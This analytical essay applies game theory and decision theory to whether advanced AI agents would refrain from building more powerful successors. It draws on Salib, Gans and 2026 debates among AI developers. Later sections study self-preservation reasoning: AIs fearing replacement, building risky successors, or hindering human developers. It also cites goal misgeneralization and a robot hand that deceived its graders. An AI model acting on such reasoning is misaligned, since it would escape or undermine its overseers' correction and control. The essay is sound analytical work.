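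The simplest test of a supposedly shared reason is to keep the facts fixed, change the final goal, and see whether the recommendation survives. Suppose three agents agree that launching a probe carries a 10% risk of creating a rival that would destroy everything they care about. They have these goals:

- One wants as many decimals of pi as possible. It can calculate one unit of them at home, or a thousand if the launch succeeds.
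- Another wants a particular garden to survive. The garden has a 99% chance if the agent stays home. A successful launch would bring back material for better defences and raise this to 99.9%.
- The third wants other planets to remain untouched. Staying home achieves this completely, and launching ruins it.

| Final goal | Value of staying home | Expected value of launching | Launches if the risk is below |
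|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals of pi | 1 | 900 | 99.9% |
| The garden | 0.99 | 0.899 | 0.9% |
| Untouched planets | 1 | 0 | Never launches |

All three would be worse off if the launch created a rival, so all three have some reason not to launch. At a 10% risk, two of them stay home, but the agent that wants decimals of pi launches. It would launch even at a 99% risk, because its goal gives it so much to gain. The recommendation to stay home therefore fails the test.

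"Don't set fire to your only computer" applies much more widely. All three agents would follow this advice, and so would almost any agent that needed time to achieve its goal. An agent that only wanted to stop running might ignore it.

A claim about restraint passes this test if the act, like starting that fire, would destroy something that almost every goal requires while advancing almost none of them. If the act would greatly advance some goals, the risk must again be too high even for the agent most eager to act.

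## Would reasons held by each agent make all of them hold back?

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant mocked the idea that people will live in harmony because they all want the same thing. He recalled a pledge that Francis I of France supposedly made about his rival, the emperor Charles V: whatever my brother Charles wants, I want too. Both men wanted Milan and fought several wars over it, and Charles's army captured Francis at the battle of Pavia in 1525.

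Each ruler had the agent-relative goal "that I rule Milan", and they fought because their goals were so alike. The same problem arises if every superintelligence wants to survive and control resources.

Two agents can often both survive, but they can't use the same matter for different purposes, and each may see the other as a threat. So a reason that nearly every agent has could lead them into conflict.

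The fourth test requires that refraining be each agent's best choice given what it expects the others to do, not just what it would choose if it were alone.

### What a lone builder gets

Suppose Alice and Bob are each deciding whether to build a successor. A successor might escape its maker's control and harm them both, but a maker that keeps control gains a lead over the other. If both refrain, each gets a utility of 4. If both build, they face more danger and neither gains a lead, so each gets 2. An agent that refrains while the other builds gets 0, because it faces the danger and falls behind. The table shows Alice's utility in each case, with two possible values for being the only builder.

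| Alice's choice | Bob refrains | Bob builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build, if she values a lead a little | 3 | 2 |
| Build, if she values a lead a lot | 5 | 2 |

If a lone builder gets 3, game theorists call this a stag hunt. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them could leave to chase a hare. Let *p* be the probability that Bob refrains. Alice's expected utilities are:

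Refraining: 4*p*

Building: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Refraining is better only if *p* is above 2/3. If Alice had no idea what Bob would do and put *p* at 1/2, she would build.

Shared beliefs don't guarantee restraint. Alice and Bob will both refrain from building successors if they expect each other to refrain, but both will build them if they expect each other to build. In either case their expectations turn out to be right, and they could agree on every fact about successors.

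A promise may not help much either. Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some games of this kind, a player wants the other to cooperate regardless of what she plans to do herself. If Alice refrains, she gets 4 if Bob also refrains and 0 if he builds. If she builds, she gets 3 if Bob refrains and 2 if he builds. She would therefore promise to refrain even if she planned to build, so her promise gives Bob no evidence about her plans.

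If a lone builder gets 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building gives Alice 5 instead of 4 if Bob refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if he builds, so she should build either way. The same is true for Bob. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would have got if neither had built. Trust can't solve this, because Alice would build even if she were certain that Bob would refrain.

One agent that is eager to build is enough to make others build too. Suppose Alice gets 5 from building alone, but Bob gets only 3. Bob would prefer to refrain if Alice did, but he knows she will build, so he builds too. The facts about successors can be the same in all three cases, with only the value of a lead differing.

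### A hundred other agents

Restraint is harder to sustain in a larger group. In a stag hunt with 101 agents, for example, an agent that refrains from building gets 4 if nobody builds and 0 if anybody does. An agent that builds gets 3 if all the others refrain and 2 otherwise.

Alice should refrain only if she thinks the chance that all hundred others will refrain is above 2/3. If each of them refrains with probability *q*, independently of the rest, she needs

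*q*¹⁰⁰ > 2/3, so *q* > 0.996

Each agent must therefore be about 99.6% likely to refrain. At 99%, the chance that all hundred refrain is 37%, which makes refraining worth 1.46 to Alice and building worth 2.37. She should build, and so should any other agent that reasons as she does. So everybody in a group can end up building even when they all prefer universal restraint and each is 99% likely to refrain.

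The calculation assumes that the agents' choices are independent. If all of them were copies of one design, they might all make the same choice, and a 99% chance of refraining would be enough. A claim about all advanced minds can't rely on this, because it has to cover minds with different origins and goals.

### Repeated play and penalties

People often cooperate because they will meet again. Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each refrains until the other builds, then builds in every later round. If each round has a 1/2 chance of being followed by another, refraining throughout is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8. Building at once is worth 5 plus an expected 2 from later rounds, or 7. With these payoffs, refraining is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is 1/3 or more.

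Repeated play can make agents hold back only if each notices when the other builds and can still respond. Civilisations many light years apart would be slow to do either. A successor might also give its maker a permanent lead, leaving the other agent unable to punish the maker. If that lead were worth 5 in every later round, building would be the better choice however many rounds there were. Repeated play is more likely to work if capabilities grow in small steps, because an agent can then respond to each broken promise before it falls too far behind.

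An outside enforcer could also change the payoffs by penalizing agents that build. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance that the enforcer catches the builder. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If it is above 2, refraining is better whatever the other agent does. An enforcer that catches half of all builders would need a penalty above 4 to get this second result.

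The enforcer must be able to inspect the agents and must remain stronger than any of them, even one that has just built a successor. It must also refrain from building a successor itself. A singleton might meet these conditions, but it would restrain others only if that served its own goals.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

Two pieces of software might be able to do something that two people can't, which is to read each other's decision-making before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied this possibility in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the text of the other before it chooses. Consider this program:

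1. Compare the other program's text with your own.
2. If they are identical, refrain.
3. Otherwise, build.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, both refrain from building. If Alice switches to any other program, Bob's program builds, and she gets at most 2 instead of 4. So neither gains by switching, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Requiring identical text is fragile, because an extra space in Bob's program would make Alice's build. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues analysed a more flexible program, which refrains if it can prove that the other program will refrain. Two such programs will both refrain, even though each needs a proof about the other. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the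 statement is "both programs will refrain". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and refrain, so the theorem's condition holds and the proof exists.

These results require each agent to know that it is reading the program the other will run. Alice could show Bob a peaceful program and run a different one, or keep a second machine that he never sees. Proving how a program will behave by reading it is also far harder for a large neural network than for a few lines of code.

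Even if Alice and Bob can fully read each other's programs, they might not hold back. If both submit "always build" in a prisoner's dilemma, neither can do better by being the only one to switch. Readable programs make joint restraint possible, but the agents still have to choose programs that produce it.

### Decisions that go together

Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983 that similar agents might cooperate without contact. If two agents reason the same way, they will probably reach the same answer. Each should therefore compare the outcome if both build with the outcome if both refrain, and choose to refrain. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

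Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *r* that Bob will make the same choice as she does. In the prisoner's dilemma, her expected utilities are:

Refraining: 4*r*

Building: 2*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 3*r*

She should refrain if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But this assumes she should treat her own choice as evidence of what Bob will do, which many decision theorists reject. They argue that her choice doesn't cause his, so whatever he does, she gets more by building. Two superintelligent agents could agree on every empirical fact and still disagree about this.

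Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 of his friends, in a game where each played against all the others for money. He hoped they would see the argument for cooperating, but 14 defected. The test was small and informal, but it shows that clever people who know the others are clever don't automatically reason alike.

Caspar Oesterheld (2017) extended the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant agents who reason much as you do. Giving some weight to their goals is evidence that they give some weight to yours, even though you will never communicate. This is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It requires a very large universe, agents who reason similarly enough, a decision theory that counts such evidence, and some idea of what the distant agents want.

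Cooperating with distant agents might not give an agent a reason to hold back. If most of them wanted more stars settled, an agent that cooperated with them would have a reason to settle more.

### Merging into one agent

Alice and Bob could avoid the game by agreeing to act as one agent with a combined goal. Harsanyi proved in 1955 what this goal must look like under certain conditions. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the merged agent all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the merged agent is indifferent whenever both of them are. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If it also favours whatever both prefer, we can write the sum, up to a change of scale, as

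U = *w* × U(Alice) + (1 − *w*) × U(Bob)

where *w* is Alice's share of the weight. The theorem leaves *w* open.

Whether the merged agent launches can depend on how we scale Alice's and Bob's utilities. At a 10% risk, launching a probe was worth 85 to Alice and −4.1 to Bob, compared with 0 for staying home. If *w* is 1/2, the merged agent values launching at 40.45 and launches. But the scale of Bob's utilities is arbitrary, and if we multiply them all by 100, the merged agent values launching at −162.5 and stays home. Alice and Bob already agree about the risk, so more evidence about it wouldn't help them choose a scale.

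They would have to bargain over the weights. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends heavily on how much power each side has and on what happens if they don't agree. If Alice can launch without Bob's consent, she has no reason to accept a deal worth less than 85 to her, so the merged agent will probably launch. If either can block a launch, the probe won't be launched unless they agree, which puts Bob in a much stronger position.

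In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch showed that when merging agents have different beliefs, the best deal gives more weight over time to whichever agent's beliefs predict events better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and a test gives a result that Alice considered 80% likely and Bob 20%, her weight becomes four times his. Both can welcome this arrangement in advance because each expects to be the better predictor.

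If Alice and Bob share their beliefs, they predict every result equally well, so the weights on their goals never change. Shared beliefs therefore make a merger simpler, but they don't determine the starting weights.

### Trade and threats

Agents can also make deals without merging. Forethought describes moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters more to the other. For example, someone who cares about litter could start recycling if someone who cares about recycling stops littering.

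Agents don't need to share any goals to trade, and different goals often help. Two groups that worship different gods may have little to offer each other, since they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either might find it easier to trade with a group that cares mostly about the environment. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts more reliable and negotiations cheaper, but also expects some reasons for trade to weaken, because investors with superintelligent advice would disagree less often about the future.

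But a trade may lead to a safer version of an act instead of restraint. Suppose Bob offers to help Alice test her probe if she delays the launch, and the tests let her reduce the risk from 10% to 1%. Launching is then worth 98.5 to Alice and 0.49 to Bob, so both now prefer that she launch, provided that the delay and the tests don't take too much time or resources. One of Forethought's examples also ends in expansion. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies.

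Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Forethought imagines an agent that doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless another agent, which does care, hands over resources. If the threat fails and is carried out, the threatened agent may end up worse off than if the two had never met. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

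An agent could threaten to stop holding back. If Bob would pay Alice not to build a successor, she has a reason to become able to build one and to seem reckless enough to do it. Other agents might then copy her, hoping to be paid too. A rule against rewarding threats would help, but agents would have to agree on what counts as a threat and be able to enforce the rule. Forethought doubts that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

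### Developers who fear AI and keep building it

Human AI developers already face a version of this problem. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that there was a real risk of AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

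The signatories were a minority, though they included many senior people. By one count quoted by Mowshowitz, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought coordinating to slow down was necessary for survival, since nobody was willing to stop alone. Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing a stop, and a third thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

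Mowshowitz thinks the wording was skilful because people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the risks. But the signatories, like the supporters of Mongin's bridge, could have different reasons for agreeing, and their agreement could end once the tools exist and somebody has to decide whether to use them.

An agent that refrains alone loses in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, since any company or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that risk fits either game. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that all its rivals had stopped. In a stag hunt, it would stop too, so the developers mainly need assurance about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would carry on, so they need penalties or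 some other way to change its choice.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered part of this question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. But he rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and it is possible to build it safely. The first reason concerns rivals, the second aims and the third facts, and removing each would require a different change.

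### Facts, aims and rivals

Much of the debate is about facts. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

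Anthropic said that, as a first step, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the same milestone by about two weeks. Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In Häggström's view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop.

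Estimates of the danger vary even more. Mowshowitz quotes criticism of the letter from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Other people doubt that companies need to coordinate at all. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive thinks market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe.

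Human developers are therefore not a clear example of agents who share all their beliefs and still build. Part of their disagreement is about the chance of disaster, and shared beliefs would remove that part. If they came to agree that the chance was above 90%, many of them might well stop.

The agents would still have different aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded his November proposal, Amodei (2026) hoped that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Two people could agree exactly on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how many patients would die while waiting, but still disagree about whether to delay.

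Money and power may matter too. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his self-interest, and points out that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that Amodei's plan would create costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't. He called this "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. If these critics are right, a company might support rules for everyone partly because it expects to do well under them.

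Fear of rivals can keep people building even when they agree about the danger and would all prefer to stop. Lifland's plan allows for this. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is roughly how someone might play a stag hunt when they aren't sure the other hunter will cooperate.

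Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. In the stag hunt, this hiring advantage would raise the payoff for refraining alone. If that payoff rose from 0 to above 2, refraining would be best whatever the other player did.

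Some evidence suggests that this can work for modest steps. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to the same. But customers and recruits who reward a company for letting in evaluators might not reward it for giving up its most advanced product. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. If each company hurries because it expects its rivals to race, those expectations help cause the race.

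Public statements don't reliably show which explanation is correct. A company that wants a slowdown and a company that only wants its rivals to slow down could both call for a joint slowdown, just as Alice would promise restraint whatever she intended to do. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which was probably a sacrifice, but Lifland's model suggests that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

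Amodei doesn't rely on goodwill. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf points out that supervisors can change what banks do because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

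Superintelligent agents might do better than these companies. They might be able to inspect each other's programs, make unbreakable commitments, or recognise that they reason alike. But they might also have no government above them and more to gain from a lead. AI systems that feared their own successors, as Salib expects some to, would still have to worry about what other systems were building.

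The prediction that every agent will hold back passes this test most easily if holding back is best for each agent even when it expects others to build successors. Otherwise, anyone defending the prediction has to identify what would keep all the agents from building, and show that it would be in place before any of them could gain by doing so. A shared fear of successors does not meet either condition for agents that have never met.

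## First case: a shared reason to stop building superintelligence

Many people fear advanced AI because nobody knows how to ensure that a very capable system will want what its makers intended. Salib points out that an AI considering building a smarter AI would have the same problem. Even if it wanted only paperclips, it would have a reason not to create something more powerful that wanted something else. That reason wouldn't depend on caring about humans or sharing a goal with any other AI.

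This kind of practical reason could pass the third test. To keep every advanced mind from building a successor, it must outweigh the help a successor could give with almost any goal, for as long as the minds are supposed to hold back. Salib concludes only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely", even after it becomes possible.

### Why a successor might want something else

Salib starts with a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system begins to take apart the computers its maker runs on. When the maker tries to switch it off, the new system fights back and wins.

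Giving the successor the same goal might not solve the problem. Engineers often train an AI with an objective function, a formula that scores what it does, and an AI could copy this formula into its successor. But if the formula rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the goal is agent-relative, and the maker has created a stronger competitor for the same metal.

An AI could avoid this by sharing a single score with its successor, or by retraining itself so that there is no second agent. Salib thinks these approaches could still fail, because an AI may not care about its score. In training, a system can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect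 every key it found. When it later had twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Salib expects this to be normal for highly capable systems. Many goals earn the same rewards during training, and concrete ones are easier to plan around. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans came to want food and sex, and kept wanting them after learning about evolution.

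Suppose the paperclip AI learned to make paperclips by bending wire, and now cares about bending. If it retrains itself, the new version may discover that casting is faster and come to care about casting instead. The new version would score higher, but the old one would regard it as a disaster. The old version couldn't easily copy its goal into the new one either, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

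Exact copies would have the same learned goals. But if the goal is "that I bend metal", the copies are again competitors with each other. Salib thinks such goals are likely, since training has to reward an AI for what it does itself. A system that got a reward whenever anybody in the world made a paperclip would learn very little. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members wouldn't choose.

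Salib concedes that faster hardware is a fairly safe improvement. But an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. Much greater speed might also change what the AI cares about. For example, a simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find the physical world almost frozen, and might soon want very different things from the person it copied.

The retraining case seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't require two agents to be rivals and because researchers have observed goal misgeneralization in real systems. The case of exact copies depends on goals being agent-relative. An AI that wanted as much bent metal as possible, whoever bent it, would have little reason to fear its copies. Salib also notes that an AI's goals are hard to read with current machine learning, but not necessarily in every possible AI. A superintelligence that could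 read its own goal and write it into a successor would have much less to fear.

### Six orders in which the abilities could emerge

Whether an AI would hold back also depends on its abilities. Salib considers three: improving itself, seeing the risk in that, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. The table shows how dangerous to humans he thinks each possible order of gaining these abilities would be, first at first sight and then if that order turned out to be likely.

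| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Pauses until it can align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low | Low |
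| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

An AI that can improve itself holds back only if it can build successors and see the risk they pose before it can align them. Otherwise, either it can already align its successors by the time it can build them, or it sees the risk only after it can align them, when the risk has gone.

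Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for an AI to see the risk, then learn to improve itself, then solve alignment, because he expects easier abilities to emerge first. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because a capable system that shares its maker's goals is only one of many the maker might build. Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and no one has solved alignment.

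However, an AI might not need to understand its goals to improve itself. It could try thousands of changes and keep those that raised its score on a test. Salib accepts that people might use such a system to improve AI and that this would be a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. His ranking is therefore more convincing for agents that plan their own improvement than for AI progress in general.

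The low figures in the last column also rest on an assumption. If alignment usually came before self-improvement, it would have to be easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so Salib expects that they would soon solve alignment too. If alignment usually came before an understanding of the risk, AIs would be becoming aligned without anyone trying, perhaps because they had discovered moral truths. But aligning a successor with itself might be much easier for an AI than aligning an AI with humans is for us. AIs could then solve their own alignment problem early while ours remained unsolved.

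### Gans's model of an AI that avoids power

The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar argument with a formal model. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a "jungle" economy, in which every agent can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every human, and always has a use for more resources, ends up owning everything. A paperclip AI starts with no strength, but it can keep gaining strength as long as this brings in more resources than it uses up.

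Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- To become more powerful, it must employ an AI that specialises in gaining power.

A maker loses control of an AI if the AI has different interests, wants more than the maker and everyone weaker possess, and is stronger than the maker. A specialist in power would meet all three conditions. If a paperclip AI built one, the specialist would use whatever it could take to gain more power, and the paperclip AI would produce no paperclips. A paperclip AI that understood this would never switch the specialist on.

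In Gans's model, an AI would still switch on other AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Like the AI that made them, the research AIs wouldn't switch on a specialist in power, because it could take their resources. So Gans's agents keep improving their technology, and avoid only creating something that could take what they have. They get resources by trading, and humans are no worse off for their existence.

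Gans considers two ways this could fail. First, the paperclip AI might design a specialist whose goal was to gather resources and hand them over. He replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was done, so it might keep gathering power after it should have stopped. Second, an AI might improve itself directly and bind its later self to its present goals. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, but accepts that the danger returns if it is.

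The result also does not apply to an AI whose own goal is power. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans writes that the greater risk may be a human who creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power. Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable, and Salib's own argument covers an AI that changes itself without using another AI. But both arguments depend on alignment remaining unsolved.

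### What the reason recommends

Neither argument gives an agent a reason to object to superintelligence in itself. Salib notes that a maker might willingly accept being replaced by a system that perfectly shared its highest priorities. For example, a machine whose goal is to have more decimals of pi calculated, no matter which system calculates them, should willingly give way to a better calculator.

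The advice to each agent is therefore not to build a successor that may have other goals until it can align the successor's goals with its own. An agent that follows this advice pauses out of self-interest and has good reason to work on alignment during the pause.

Suppose Alice solves the problem first. She no longer has a reason to wait, and she can build a superintelligence that wants to reach the stars as much as she does. Bob, who wants to stay home, now has more to fear, because Alice's successor will be powerful and will pursue a goal he doesn't share. Alice and Bob had the same reason to pause, but neither wanted the other to succeed.

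The pause would probably also be shortest for the most capable minds. Salib's argument is most plausible for AIs at about human level, which would find alignment roughly as hard as we do. A superintelligence would be more likely to solve it, so the argument is weakest for the minds the original claim was about.

### When building a successor pays

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online essay, draws a stronger conclusion from the same idea. It argues that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals, so a rapid takeoff by a misaligned AI is impossible unless that AI can solve alignment. But agents often accept risks when they have enough to gain.

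Suppose an agent now attains 10% of what it wants. An aligned successor would attain 90% of it, and a misaligned one nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the successor is aligned, and suppose the agent's utility is simply the share it attains. Then:

Holding back: 0.1

Building: 0.9*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9*q*

An agent that now attains 10% of what it wants should build if *q* is above 1/9, but an agent that already attains 80% should build only if *q* is above 8/9. Suppose they agree that *q* is 1/2. Each can then expect to attain 45% of what it wants by building, which is a gain for the first agent and a loss for the second. So the first builds and the second doesn't, although they agree on every fact about the successor.

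More generally, let *n* be what the agent attains now, *a* what an aligned successor would attain for it and *m* what a misaligned one would leave. Building pays if

*q* > (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*a* − *m*)

In the table, an aligned successor always attains 90%.

| What the agent attains now | What a misaligned successor would leave | Building pays if the chance of alignment is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 11% |
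| 80% | Nothing | 89% |
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | Something as bad as full success is good | 58% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

An agent that thinks a misaligned successor would be much worse than nothing has a strong reason for caution, even if it is badly off now. But if an agent is about to lose everything, it has no such reason, and any chance that the successor is aligned is worth taking.

Agents can also wait, which is the best argument for a pause. Suppose the agent that attains 10% could raise *q* from 1/2 to 0.95 by doing more research. Building later would then be worth 0.855 instead of 0.45. If we ignore the little it attains in the meantime, waiting is better if its chance of surviving to finish the research is above 53%. An agent that was safe from interference could wait for a very long time, but one whose developers planned to replace it next month might not be able to.

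### Could an agent improve without much risk?

An agent might try to preserve its goals by taking many small steps toward superintelligence instead of one large one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes the same method for aligning AI with humans. It argues that each generation would need to align only a slightly more capable successor, which could then align the next, so no system would ever have to control something vastly smarter than itself.

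Critics of the essay replied that it assumes a trustworthy AI to start with. This objection doesn't apply to an AI that only wants to preserve its own goals, because nobody has to align it first. But critics also objected that training rewards whatever the overseer can't distinguish from success. They cited a simulated robot hand that fooled the people grading it by only appearing to hold a ball. An AI could similarly approve a successor that only appeared to share its goals.

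Small risks also add up. If the climb takes 20 steps and any failure is fatal, the agent that attains 10% would accept steps that each had a 90% chance of preserving its goals. The agent that attains 80% would need more than 99.4% at each step. Success also makes an agent more cautious. If the first agent reached 60% partway up, it should continue only if the rest of the climb had at least a two-thirds chance of success. The agent might eventually plateau, but at a much higher level than where it started.

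Running more copies of an agent may be safer than altering its mind. The agent could give each copy a single task and delete it afterwards, so the copy would have little time to drift or compete. It could also buy faster chips or build narrow tools. A defender of Salib could reply that he doesn't mean these kinds of improvements, since they are unlikely to change anyone's goals. This reply makes his prediction easier to defend, but leaves open how powerful an agent could become without making a riskier change.

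*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. In a few months, they could do more alignment research than the whole field has done so far. If an AI could safely run that many copies of itself, it might use them to solve alignment and end its own pause.

### Could an AI copy its goals more easily than we can?

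Human goals are complicated, and people often can't describe them. An AI might have a simpler goal, know more about how its own mind works, and be able to test changes on copies of itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs may interpret an AI's mind more easily than we can, because they might "think" in the same language.

Salib replies that a simple objective function doesn't guarantee simple goals, as the AI that cared about bending shows. This is a good reply for systems trained as they are today, but it doesn't show that the difficulty would be the same for every AI. Those with the simplest goals might overcome it first. An AI whose goal was to compute decimals of pi could be ready to build superintelligence while one that cared about friendship, fairness and art was still trying to describe what it wanted to preserve.

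### Rivals, replacement and indifference

The calculation assumes that if an agent holds back, nobody else builds. Suppose instead that a rival may build first and leave the agent with nothing, unless the agent builds now. For the agent that attains 80%, building with a one-half chance of alignment is still worth 0.45. Holding back is worth 0.8 times the chance that no rival succeeds. Building is therefore better if the chance that a rival succeeds is above about 44%.

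Salib answers that AIs may be better than humans at coordinating, perhaps because they can read each other's programs. He also expects there to be very few AIs at first, and the first one able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with. But human developers might still build something more capable, whatever that AI did. Salib suggests that AIs might try to hinder those developers.

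He also notes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. If an AI expects its developers to replace it with something that has other goals, it may gain almost nothing by holding back, and even building a successor it has doubts about may be an improvement. The AIs with the most reason to take that risk could therefore be the ones that humans control most closely.

Some agents wouldn't mind if their successors had other goals. An agent that wanted the most intelligent minds possible to exist would count almost any superintelligence as a success. An agent that cared only about finishing today's task would have no reason to worry about what a successor did tomorrow, so it would train a better model if that were the task. The usual argument for keeping one's goals applies to agents that care about how the future turns out, and not every capable system has to care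 about that.

### Have AI systems held back so far?

Salib expects AI progress to plateau for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, at least "if AIs have their way". By human level he means about as good as an average person at every cognitive task. We can compare this prediction with events.

No plateau had appeared by late 2026. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published evidence that the abilities AI research depends on were improving rapidly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

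AI now does much of the work of building AI. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic estimates, according to The Decoder, that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic stressed in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions.

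Another team at METR spent eleven weeks examining how much this help speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

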